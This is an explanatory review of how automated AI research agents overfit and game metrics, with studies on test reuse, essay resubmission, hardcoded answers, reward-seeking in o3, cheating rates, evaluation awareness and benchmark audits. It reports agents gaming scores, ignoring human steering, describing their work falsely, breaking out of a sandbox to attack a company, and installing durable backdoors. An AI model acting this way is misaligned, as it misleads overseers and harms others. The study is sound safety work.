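- **Models resemble one another.** *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) shows that image classifiers make largely the same predictions, so testing many of them uses up a test set more slowly. Agents that share code may also produce similar methods, but they pool everything the scores have taught them.
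- **Many tasks have many possible answers.** According to *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019), more classes make this kind of overfitting harder. ImageNet has 1,000 classes. The PGR tasks in the Claude experiment had two, which is the easiest case to exploit.

The number of scores matters too. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) notes that by 2024 ARC Prize, a reasoning competition, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks. The competition's organisers acknowledged the risk of overfitting. A team of AI agents could accumulate that many scores much sooner than human competitors.

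### Tests on research agents

Agents do not always overfit. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) gave research agents based on Claude Opus eight tasks, including image recognition, language modelling and reward modelling. The agents ran for up to several hundred iterations and saw only an exact score for each model. The models' scores on the reused data stayed close to their scores on data the agents never saw.

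Bertran and colleagues think this is because good research strategies are short. They summarised each agent's best methods in at most 32 tokens (roughly, word fragments) and gave the summary to a fresh agent that had only the training data. The fresh agent matched the original on 38 of 41 methods. A summary that short has little room for quirks of the test.

They then replaced the exact score with a single bit, which told the agent whether its model had beaten the best so far. The agents did at least as well on all eight tasks, so they seem to have had little use for the extra digits. For classification tasks, this rule also provides a guarantee. If the agent may submit $T$ models, the first $j$ improvements can fall in only $N_j = \binom{T-1}{j-1}$ patterns, and the measured accuracy of the $j$-th is within

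$$\varepsilon_j = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N_j/\delta_j)}{2n}}$$

of the truth, except with probability $\delta_j$. With 50 submissions, up to seven improvements, 5,000 questions and 95% confidence overall, the limit is 2.4 points for the first improvement and 4.7 for the seventh. With 200 questions the seventh limit would be 23 points, which is more than the whole gap in the PGR example.

The good behaviour did not hold when Bertran and colleagues gave agents direct access to the test examples and told them to maximise the score at all costs. Of the 102 resulting methods, 38 scored over 10% better on those examples than on unseen data. Fresh agents working from short summaries of the methods could not reproduce any of these 38, and also failed on 6 of the other 64, so the summaries work fairly well as a test for overfitting.

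In other settings, models have overfitted without such an instruction. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) reports that language models searching for better programs fitted their code to the particular configurations in the evaluation. Wen and colleagues' agents also overfitted with access only to scores. They submitted lists of predictions, which are easy to change one at a time, while Bertran and colleagues' agents submitted trained models to tests with at least 5,000 examples. These differences might explain the contrast, but nobody has varied them separately.

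Even a single bit leaks something. Whenever the system of Jin and colleagues accepts a change because it also improved the test score, the search learns a little about that test. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, account for this leak with a procedure called REUSE. It reports only which change it has accepted, if any, and demands stronger evidence as the number of possible decision histories grows. In round $t$, after $p$ acceptances and with $K$ candidates per round, each comparison may go wrong with a probability of at most

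$$\frac{\alpha}{H K}\cdot w_t v_p, \qquad \text{where } H = K^p\binom{t-1}{p}$$

$H$ is the number of decision histories that could have led to this point. $\alpha$ is the total error allowed, and the weights $w_t$ and $v_p$ divide it between rounds and acceptances.

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which spent 200 rounds improving a program that classifies types of forest. With 2,000 test examples, 30 runs of each rule gave these results:

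| Rule for accepting changes | Acceptances per run | False acceptances, all runs | Final true gain | Overstatement of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score wins | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 points | 0.43 points |
| Error allowance split evenly | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 points | 0.21 points |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 points | 0.05 points |

A false acceptance is an accepted change that brought no improvement on separate data. Nearly a fifth of the simplest rule's acceptances were false, but the rule still produced as good a program as REUSE did and overstated the gain by less than half a point. The main benefit of REUSE is therefore knowing which changes were real improvements, which matters when researchers want to learn from them or apply them elsewhere. The smallest gain that REUSE can reliably detect also rises steeply over successive rounds. If two programs disagree on 10% of 2,000 examples, that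 minimum is about 2.7 points in the first round and about 6 points in round 100 after three acceptances. The experiment used a small model and a simple task, so it provides little evidence about an agent that works out how the scorer behaves.

### What a leak-proof scorer cannot fix

All these guarantees apply to new questions from the same source as the test. They also assume that the agent learns about the test only through its score. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption would be false if the model had memorised the questions in pretraining.

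Even within those limits, a protected scorer will still approve a method that raises the metric for the wrong reason. The agents that ran programs to see which ones worked would have succeeded just as well on any new set of programs. The Ladder would have reported a large improvement, and REUSE would have correctly certified it, because accuracy really had risen. Similarly, a badly trained ceiling model inflates PGR however many fresh questions the laboratory buys.

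## What automated researchers do when the score and the purpose diverge

The agents that Wen and colleagues set to raise performance gap recovered (PGR) kept finding shortcuts, and a leak-proof scorer would not have stopped all of them. Other teams have since described in detail automated research on different problems, from recommending books to writing an essay. Their agents sometimes memorised answers or resubmitted the same work until it got a lucky score. In a few cases, they did useful work that the score did not reward.

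### Resubmitting for luck

In August 2026 Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation, described three of its automated research tasks. In each task, four to six Claude agents worked in parallel and submitted their findings to a server, which scored them on hidden data and posted the scores on a leaderboard. All the agents could see the leaderboard and read one another's submissions. A run usually lasted about 16 hours and produced a couple of hundred submissions.

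One task was to teach a model bundles of invented concepts, such as a link between the colour red, dogs and triangles. A model that has learned this bundle should be able to fill in the rest when it sees only part of it. The score was accuracy on hidden examples, and training had to leave the model's general coherence above a set minimum.

The score rose steadily, and the researcher in charge thought the run had gone well. But when the team questioned individual agents at various points, it found that one had abandoned its own experiment to copy a rival's. Another had decided that the public development metric was uninformative and was optimising directly against the hidden one. A third had concluded that differences in the hidden score were mostly noise, so it made more than ten submissions in a row with nearly identical settings, hoping that one would score well by chance. Arcadia judged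 that none of this had spoiled the run as a whole.

In another task, the agents all ended up submitting the same text repeatedly until it happened to get a new record score. They had to collect evidence for a blog post arguing that Claude's opinions about AI safety had spread to the safety researchers who use it, and a language model judged the post on several criteria. The agents worked out early on how the judge scored and that its scores were noisy. After about 150 submissions, little about the post had changed except its wording and the order of its sentences.

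Resubmitting an unchanged essay is an efficient way to climb a leaderboard that shows only the highest score. If the judge's scores for the essay have a standard deviation of three points, the best of 30 submissions will score about six points above the essay's true average. Finding new evidence that makes the essay one point better takes more work and raises the expected highest score by only one point. A leaderboard that showed each text's average score would not reward resubmission.

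People tried to steer the agents back to proper research during the run, but the agents prioritised their original instruction to maximise the score. The same thing happened when Arcadia repeated the task without interventions, using Claude Opus 4.8 instead of Claude Fable 5. Arcadia suspects that fixing the essay's conclusion in advance made the problem worse, because the agents may have inferred that misrepresentation was acceptable.

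The agents did best on the remaining task, even though its metric was useless almost from the start. They had to give a model a backdoor (a hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger) that would survive further training, without harming the model's general abilities. Arcadia's test fine-tuned each submitted model in the same way and then checked whether the backdoor still worked. The agents' methods immediately reached the maximum score, so the test could no longer be used to tell which methods were better. The agents then built harder tests of their own, used them to compare methods, and found a way to install backdoors that random fine-tuning does not remove. A repeat with one fewer agent had much the same result.

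According to Arcadia, the agents pursued the purpose of the task because they had no way left to pursue the score. The task itself may also have helped, since an agent can make a harder test for a backdoor simply by fine-tuning the model more aggressively, whereas it is far from obvious how to build a better judge of essays. Three tasks are too few to separate these explanations.

### Memorising the answers

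Arcadia's agents could exploit noise in the scores. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues, 2026) compared two coding agents on a problem from a real app and found that an agent can exploit the test questions even when the scorer always gives the same program the same score.

The app checks how well people have memorised the Quran. Its program receives an error-prone transcript from a speech recogniser and must identify which verses the person recited and where to split the transcript between them. It must also reject recordings with no recitation. The score adds up the three kinds of error, so lower is better, and an empty program scores 2.

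Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8, and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, each had three runs of up to 30 experiments or one hour. All six runs found the same basic algorithm. The Claude runs stopped after 12 or 13 experiments, with an average score of 0.078. The Codex runs continued longer and reached 0.007.

Codex gained much of this lead by memorising answers. Its three final programs had 19, 39 and 41 verse numbers written directly into the code, while Claude's had none. One Codex program even matched a single garbled transcript to its answer. This was easy because the scorer used the same recordings throughout and printed the correct verses whenever a program got them wrong. Claude saw the same reports but refused to add exceptions for single recordings, and described the remaining errors as unwinnable.

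The instructions did not forbid memorisation. Askarbekuly and colleagues also warn against reading the result as a lasting difference between the two companies' agents, because each agent was run three times on one task. They cite an earlier benchmark on which both agents hardcoded answers.

For a second study, they changed four things at once. They kept 107 of the 258 recordings for a held-out test, stopped printing the correct answers, told the agents about the held-out test, and gave each run its own isolated copy of the project. They isolated the runs because a Codex run had read a Claude run's unfinished solution through a shared version-control database, and Claude runs had twice saved notes addressed to "future runs" in their long-term memory.

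The memorised answers disappeared. These are the average scores over three runs:

| Agent | Score during the search | Held-out score for finding and splitting verses | Held-out score including rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 0.069 | 0.121 | 0.121 |
| Codex | 0.020 | 0.085 | 0.251 |

Codex looks worse in the last column because one of its programs accepted a recording with no recitation. The held-out test had only two such recordings, so that mistake added 0.5 to the run's score. Codex was better and more consistent at the main task of finding and splitting verses.

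The best program scored 0.079 on the held-out test, against 0.760 for the pipeline that people had built over several months, and the app now uses the new program. This surprised the researchers, who had expected the agent that memorised answers in the first study to produce programs that would not transfer. The agent's extra optimisation was mostly wasted, but it did not harm the underlying method. An agent's willingness to exploit a metric is therefore poor evidence about the quality of the rest of its work.

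The study made all four changes at once, so it cannot show whether telling the agents about the held-out test would have been enough on its own. Withholding the answers probably accounts for much of the effect, because it left Codex with little to memorise.

### A loop that changed its own target

A second score can also help a research system detect that its first one has stopped working. *A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Amazon that trained a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model for a public logic-puzzle competition. In each of four rounds, eight agents tried different changes to the training data and settings. Another agent then studied their results and wrote the search policy for the next round. It had both an internal development score and the score on the competition's public leaderboard.

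| Round | Internal score | Leaderboard score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

For two rounds, the internal and leaderboard scores rose together, so the internal score was a good guide. In the third round, the agents concentrated on equation puzzles, which looked like the model's weakest area. They raised its score on these puzzles from about 0.65 to as much as 0.82, and the overall internal score to between 0.93 and 0.94. Their models' leaderboard scores stayed between 0.84 and 0.85.

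The agents also tried giving equation puzzles less weight in training. The internal score for those puzzles fell, but the leaderboard score did not. Together, these results suggested that equation puzzles were not holding the model back. The next policy was to look for changes that would improve the leaderboard score even if they lowered the internal one, and the final model came within one point of the best human entry.

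Shi, He and colleagues present this as evidence that an automated system can revise what it counts as evidence. But people had given the system rules that its agents could not edit, and these rules made the leaderboard authoritative and told the system to use the gap between the two scores to calibrate the internal one. The system still did useful work in noticing the gap, finding its source and devising a response, but it did not have to decide which score to believe. It also had no reason to ask whether the leaderboard itself was a good measure of reasoning.

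The evidence is also weak. The last round gained one point on the leaderboard, in a single campaign that nobody has repeated. The final score of 0.86 is not a held-out result either, because the system consulted the leaderboard throughout.

### Metrics that the agents did not question

Agents seem much less likely to change course when they have no second score that people have declared authoritative. In *AutoResearch at Production Scale*, Chandran, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran agents for twelve weeks on two parts of Amazon's book recommendations, with more than 220 experiments in all.

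One part sorts books into a hierarchy, with broad clusters that divide into finer ones. The main metric was weighted coherence,

$$0.5\,L_1 + 0.3\,L_2 + 0.2\,L_3$$

where $L_1$ is the average similarity of books within the broadest clusters, and $L_2$ and $L_3$ are the same for the next two levels. The agents more than doubled it, from 0.348 for a version that people had tuned by hand to 0.735.

An agent found that it could raise coherence by allowing more clusters, because books in a small cluster tend to be more alike than books in a large one. But many of the deeper clusters ended up containing a single book, which doesn't help someone browsing for similar books. The agent did this without changing the scoring program, which it had no permission to edit.

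The researchers restricted the hierarchy and added targets for genre purity and typical cluster size. The agents ran over 150 experiments across 15 runs, and no run met all three targets together. The researchers, not the agents, concluded from these results that the targets conflicted and that no amount of tuning would reconcile them, so they designed a further processing step outside the model.

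Chandran and colleagues call this metric fixation. They reduced it by reporting several metrics, explaining in the instructions why each one mattered, and having people check the work between runs, but they still consider it unsolved. It results partly from how people design these systems, because an agent that was allowed to change only the model could not act directly on doubts about the metric, though it could have reported them.

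An agent on the other part of the project came closer to questioning its task. Its metric measured how often the six books most similar to a customer's purchase included the customer's next purchase. The purchase data covered only about 17% of the catalogue, and the version people built had left out the rest. While working on an unrelated experiment, the agent noticed the gap and wrote a fallback that placed the missing books by their text, which increased coverage 5.8-fold in one step.

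Nobody had asked the agent to do this, and the metric did not reward it. Wider coverage tends to lower the score. The agent could spot the problem because its instructions happened to include statistics about the data, and the researchers think that without them it would have kept optimising the same 17% indefinitely. Giving agents more information about the purpose and the data may therefore matter as much as refining the metric.

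### Instructions, leaderboards and training

The simplest explanation for score-chasing is that people ask for it. Arcadia's agents were told to maximise a score, and an agent that resubmits an essay 30 times is following that instruction. If this is right, the remedy is to tell agents the real goal.

Telling an agent the real goal does not always make it pursue that goal. One developer had Claude Fable write an algorithm that redraws images as polygons, and told it that its true goal was its score on a hidden test set and that the validation scores it could see were only a proxy. The agent's last 13 submissions were still variations of one algorithm with different random seeds, chosen to lower the validation error. The instructions required 20 submissions, so the agent may have run out of ideas before reaching that number. Other cases are harder to excuse. *The State of Reward Hacking in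 AI September 2026* (2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes agents that ignore instructions not to cheat while referring to those instructions in their reasoning.

A visible leaderboard may add to the pressure to chase the score. During Arcadia's essay task, one agent restarted with an empty context, so it had no record of its earlier work. It stopped resubmitting essays and began to collect and analyse data from a research forum. When it lost first place on the leaderboard, it immediately returned to chasing the score. This is one incident, but it suggests that score-chasing partly builds up within a run and that a restart can interrupt it.

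Training may be a deeper cause. During reinforcement learning with an automatic grader, a model may learn to do what the developers want, or it may learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. If the grader rewards what the developers want, both lead to the same behaviour.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to separate the score from the purpose. It uses versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a capability-focused training run with no safety training.

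1. They wrote two sets of synthetic documents. One described a grader that rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other reversed the two preferences.
2. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on each set, so that the copies held opposite beliefs.
3. They gave both copies a coding task in which the model could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

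Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have been easier, but a capable model might not have believed it or might have realised it was being tested. The table gives the share of runs in which each model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

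During training, the effect of the model's belief about what the grader wanted grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Late in training, the model mostly did what it believed the grader wanted, even though it believed the company's leadership wanted the opposite. Its tendency to side with the grader also rose on average across 14 coding evaluations. In a separate test, training the open model gpt-oss-120b to reward-hack raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

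Højmark and colleagues expect more reinforcement learning to strengthen this tendency, because predicting the grader works in many different training tasks. They also think it depends on context, so a model might behave normally in conversation and reason about graders only on tasks that resemble its training. Automated research closely resembles that training because it also has a sandbox, a task description and a score.

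However, the o3 versions lacked the safety training that companies give to the models they release, and none of the research runs described above used those versions. Training also cannot be the whole explanation, because Claude Opus 4.8 memorised nothing in any of the Quran runs but resubmitted its essay in the hope of a luckier score in Arcadia's repeat. The two tasks differed in their instructions, in whether the score was noisy, and in whether the agents could see rivals. Any of these might explain why the model behaved differently.

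### How cheating rates are changing

In mid-2026, the newest models cheated often enough to interfere with measurement. In June, METR (2026) tried to estimate the length of software tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, and found that the estimate depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. The model had a higher detected cheating rate than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software.

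Every model that the UK's AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks tried to cheat at least sometimes, according to figures the institute published in July (Axios, *AI's alarming new skill*, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. That month OpenAI confirmed that its agents had broken out of an offline sandbox during a cybersecurity benchmark and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's scorer.

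Later models have done better. In September OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation that used more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks. The widest comparison so far is Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company launched on 1 December. Its reward-hacking test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using. Faisal gives the fuller set of results:

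| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These figures cannot be combined with the earlier ones into a single trend, because each organisation used different tasks and its own definition of cheating. The fall from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 is more informative because both were given the same test, although the interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers. The differences between companies are very large, so a laboratory's choice of model could matter more than the general trend.

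Other tests give less reassuring results for the same models. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on a benchmark still in development, and Opus 5.5 in about 30%. Some of Fable 5.2's solutions looked honest at first because the model had described them falsely, giving numbers that differed from those in its code.

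peralice then took one environment in which Fable 5.2 often cheated and added a sentence stating that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same sentence made almost no difference, with rates of 57% and 53%. The work took only a couple of days and its author calls it tentative, but it raises the possibility that some of the recent improvement appears only when a model thinks somebody is testing it.

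Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2, a closely related model, gives some support to this. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity found that awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company did not report whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

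In the o3 experiment, the late version of o3 broke its promise only 9% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, so it would have done well on an honesty test. A low cheating rate can mean that a model has stopped putting the score first, or that it has learned that graders penalise cheating. The two kinds of model could behave very differently in an automated research run whose only grader is a program that returns a number.

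Asking the agent whether it cheated is not a reliable check either. In its July tests, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that models did not consistently admit to attempting to cheat, and called it wrong less than half the time. Even when they admitted it, they often described it as allowed, perhaps because they had misunderstood the rules.

### Whether less cheating means less drift

Even if the improvement is real and agents soon stop cheating altogether, a score can still drift from the goal when an agent follows every rule. An end to cheating would make scores more trustworthy, because no agent would extract test labels or tamper with a scorer, and researchers would spend less time patching their environments.

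In the third round of A-Evolve-Training, the agents added training data for the area where the model looked weakest, as a human team might well have done. They broke no rule, but the internal score overstated the result by eight points. Codex's programs no longer contained memorised answers in its second set of runs on the Quran task, but in two of the three runs, their errors on held-out recordings were still about ten times as large as those on the recordings Codex had optimised against.

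Much of the other behaviour falls into a grey area. The AI Security Institute counts an action as cheating if it is out of scope or explicitly prohibited. By that definition, Codex's memorised verses arguably aren't cheating, since the instructions allowed any change to the program that lowered the score. Nor, arguably, is resubmitting an essay, at least until somebody tells the agent to stop. A wider definition would cover these cases, but someone would then have to judge what the people who set the task wanted, which the metric failed to capture.

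Drift could increase as cheating falls, because more capable agents try more ideas and find better ones, which pushes a metric further from the conditions in which people checked it. Honesty also doesn't reduce the share of a winning score that is due to luck. An honest agent would help more if it also volunteered its doubts, as Claude and Codex did in the Quran study. They independently flagged the same recording as probably mislabelled, and people who later checked it agreed.

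Tests of cheating do not measure this kind of drift, because they record what an agent did rather than how far its score overstates the result. Running successive models on a task like the Quran one, and also scoring their results on recordings the agents never see, would measure it directly. If the gap between the two scores stayed the same while the cheating rate fell, better-behaved agents would not have made the metric more reliable.

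## Checking a metric before it is optimised

Some of the faults that agents exploited were present before any search began. Arcadia's essay judge gave noisy scores, and the scorer for the Quran app printed the correct verses whenever a program missed them. A laboratory can look for faults like these before it lets an agent optimise a metric. This check takes little work compared with a long run, and it also provides a baseline for how well the metric tracks the goal.

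### Construct validity

The main idea behind auditing a metric is construct validity, the degree to which a score supports claims about the property it is supposed to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers wanted to measure things like personality that nobody can observe directly. For example, problems in school maths competitions that ban calculators have numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. A language model that does well on these problems may still fail with larger numbers, so its score is weaker evidence about mathematical reasoning in general.

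*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the benchmark papers defined the property they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". Only 53% gave any evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Many of these benchmarks may still be valid, but their users often cannot tell.

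The definition implies several practical checks. The labels must be correct, and the sample must be large enough to tell a real gain from noise. The score should rise when the property improves and stay the same when something irrelevant changes.

Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AutoMetrics*, turn the last two requirements into numbers. They take $N$ outputs and have a language model make a worse version of each one. They also make a version of equal quality, for example by rephrasing or reordering the text. If $s$ is the normalised score,

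$$\text{Sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[s^{(i)}_{\text{worse}} < s^{(i)}_{\text{orig}}\big], \qquad \text{Stability} = 1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big|s^{(i)}_{\text{orig}}-s^{(i)}_{\text{same}}\big|$$

Sensitivity is the share of damaged outputs that get a lower score, and stability is 1 if rewording never changes the score. Neither measure is very informative on its own, because a scorer that gives every output the same score has a stability of 1 and a sensitivity of 0. A scorer that gives random scores between 0 and 1 has a sensitivity of about 0.5 and a stability of about 0.67.

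A stability test on Arcadia's judge would have shown that rewording an essay could change its score, and therefore that resubmitting a reworded essay might raise it. Sensitivity is harder to establish, because a scorer may detect deliberate damage but miss the small differences in quality between two good research methods.

### An admission protocol

Chen and colleagues set out a full procedure for admitting benchmarks to an automated research run. Their agents trained small open models to reduce ten alignment failures, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth). For each failure, the agents optimised a combined score from three to five benchmarks. The score on each one was the headroom closed, which is the share of the distance from the model's starting score to a perfect score that a method closes:

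$$\text{headroom closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

Before admitting a benchmark, the researchers read about 25 of its examples and 25 model responses by hand. They required it to meet four criteria:

- **Label correctness.** The answers marked as correct really are correct in the examples they read.
- **Distinctiveness.** The benchmark differs from the others for the same failure in its subject, the way its authors made the data, its scorer or its form of interaction. Otherwise the combined score could count one thing several times.
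- **Behavioural validity.** The responses show the behaviour in question, and not a model that has misunderstood the task.
- **Runtime.** The evaluation finishes in about 30 minutes. If the full version takes longer, the researchers use a representative subsample, or replace a slow judge with another one after checking that it reproduces the original grading.

The researchers then checked whether each benchmark suited the model they planned to train. They required a baseline score between 0.05 and 0.9 and at least 25 scorable samples. A model that starts above 0.9 has little room to improve, and one that starts near zero may lack the ability to do the task, which is a different problem from bad behaviour. If a benchmark had many questions generated from one template, the researchers counted the underlying scenarios rather than the questions, since near-copies add little information.

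These limits are fairly loose, because headroom closed magnifies noise in the same way as performance gap recovered (PGR). With 200 examples (about the average in the study) and a baseline of 0.5, sampling error in the trained model's score gives headroom closed a standard error of about 0.07. This rises to 0.21 with a baseline of 0.9, and to 0.6 if there are also only 25 examples. On a benchmark that barely met both limits, a researcher therefore could not distinguish a useless method from one that closed half of the gap.

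The same study shows why a laboratory should work out the smallest change that each test can detect. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's general knowledge, maths or ability to follow instructions. With 200 to 300 questions per test, this check usually misses a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell under the reported method for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases, but all ten passed the check. They acknowledge that the check can rule out a collapse but cannot show that the model's abilities are unchanged.

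### What a sample of 25 can miss

If a share $e$ of the labels is wrong, the chance that $n$ randomly chosen examples include none of the wrong ones is $(1-e)^n$.

| Share of wrong labels | Chance that 25 examples include none | Chance that 100 examples include none |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78% | 37% |
| 2% | 60% | 13% |
| 5% | 28% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 7% | Below 0.01% |

When the error rate is 5%, more than a quarter of 25-example samples contain no errors. Finding no errors in 25 examples rules out only error rates above about 11%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of 5% takes 59 examples without an error. These figures assume that the reader recognises every error. A reader who recognises only half of them would find none in 53% of 25-example samples when the error rate is 5%.

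A few randomly wrong labels do little harm to a comparison between ordinary methods, because they affect all the methods about equally. Wrong labels are more harmful if they follow a pattern that an agent can learn. Reading a sample of responses is a poor way to find scoring faults that ordinary responses never trigger. For example, if a scorer gives full marks for an empty answer, reading 25 responses from a model that always tries to answer won't reveal the fault.

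### Tests with known answers

A better way to find such faults is to submit something whose correct score is already known. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents. Some of its airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that does not allow changes. The scorer counts these as successes if the booking database stays the same. An agent that does nothing therefore passes 38% of the airline tasks, more than the 35% passed by an agent based on GPT-4o.

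Zhu and colleagues distinguish two conditions that a benchmark for AI agents must meet. Task validity means that an agent can succeed if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is meant to test. Outcome validity means that a passing result shows the agent really succeeded. They assessed ten popular benchmarks and found problems with task validity in seven and with outcome validity in seven.

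Different submissions reveal different faults:

- **An agent that does nothing** shows how much of the score needs no work, as in τ-bench.
- **A constant or random responder** shows how much can come from guessing or from one fixed habit. A model that refuses every request would get a perfect score on a test that measures only how often models comply with harmful ones.
- **A solution known to be good** should pass. In OSWorld, a test of computer use, websites had changed since the benchmark's release and broken 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome browser section. Zhu and colleagues found that this lowered one agent's score on the section by 28 percentage points.
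- **A solution known to be bad** should fail. KernelBench, which tests programs for graphics chips, varied the numbers it fed to each program but not the shape or memory layout of the data. As a result, it overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 points.

Zhu and colleagues also used their checklist to repair CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark. One of its scorers searched a log for a particular command without checking that the command had run. Their fixes reduced the overestimate of agents' performance by 33 percentage points.

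PGR has several known answers of its own. Suppose the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling model scores 80% and the two possible answers are equally common:

| Submission | Expected PGR |
|---|---|
| The same answer to every question | −0.5 |
| Random answers | −0.5 on average |
| The teacher's own answers | 0 |
| The ceiling model's answers | 1 |

A wrong result here would point to a fault in the scorer or the test data, but a correct result would not show that PGR measures weak-to-strong supervision. To test that, an experimenter could replace the teacher's labels with random ones and run a method again. If PGR hardly falls, the method is getting its score from something other than the teacher's labels. This control would catch a method that runs programs to see which ones work, even if nobody had anticipated that shortcut, but only after somebody had submitted such a method. Testing the metric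 on a method known to be good is harder, because none of the weak-to-strong methods tried by 2025 helped on every dataset.

### Using agents to search for flaws

People can think of only so many test submissions, and several teams in 2026 used AI agents to look for flaws more widely. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models check each task for contradictions between its instructions, reference solution, scoring script and software environment. In one scientific benchmark, the models found 12 defects that several rounds of human review had missed, and the benchmark's creators confirmed all 12. In one case, the instructions named one data file and the reference solution used another.

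On 50 biology tasks, five models together found 20 of the 24 problems that experts had independently identified, for less than $15. The best single model found 13. However, the five models produced 383 findings, including duplicates, and someone still had to decide which were real. Tu and colleagues estimate that reviewing all the findings that did not match the experts' took less than an hour.

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar method to 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. Its auditor flagged a major problem, one that makes the task unsolvable, in 25.7% of the tasks. The rate was 13.2% for maths and 42.2% for safety and alignment, the highest of the nine fields. About half of the problems in safety benchmarks concerned grading, such as unreliable AI judges or tests that covered too little.

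These percentages are estimates, because the auditor makes mistakes. An audit of a coding benchmark found 14 of the 21 problems that the benchmark's maintainers independently fixed, and partly identified three more. Of the audit's 24 findings on those tasks, 14 matched a fix exactly, though some of the others may have been real problems that the maintainers had not fixed.

Both of these audits mainly find honest mistakes, many of which make good work fail. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, looked for the opposite kind of fault. Their system, BenchJack, uses a coding agent to raise a benchmark's score without doing any of the tasks:

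1. The agent maps how the benchmark works and where the scorer relies on something that a contestant can change.
2. It searches the benchmark for eight common kinds of flaw.
3. It builds a working exploit and runs it through the official scorer, which confirms that the flaw is real.

BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten well-known benchmarks and got near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving any tasks. A second agent then tried to repair the benchmarks. One round of repairs blocked almost all the original exploits. But when BenchJack searched again, the share of exploitable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. On those four, up to three rounds of attack and repair reduced the share from nearly 100% to below 10%, and to zero on two of them.

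Most of the other benchmarks had a design problem that small repairs could not fix, such as running the agent and the scorer in the same process. Wen and colleagues' agents also kept finding new hacks after repairs. A search like BenchJack's before the run might have found some of these hacks.

An auditing agent also needs to be told what the metric is for. One that looks only for undeserved marks might not flag running the programs in the PGR coding task, which gives mostly correct answers but defeats the purpose of the task. A result of zero exploitable tasks means only that this auditor found no more exploits, and a stronger auditor might find more.

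### AI judges as metrics

Many research outputs, such as essays and explanations, have no answer that a simple program can check, so laboratories often use a language model as the judge. They usually validate the judge by comparing its verdicts with those of human experts on a sample of ordinary outputs.

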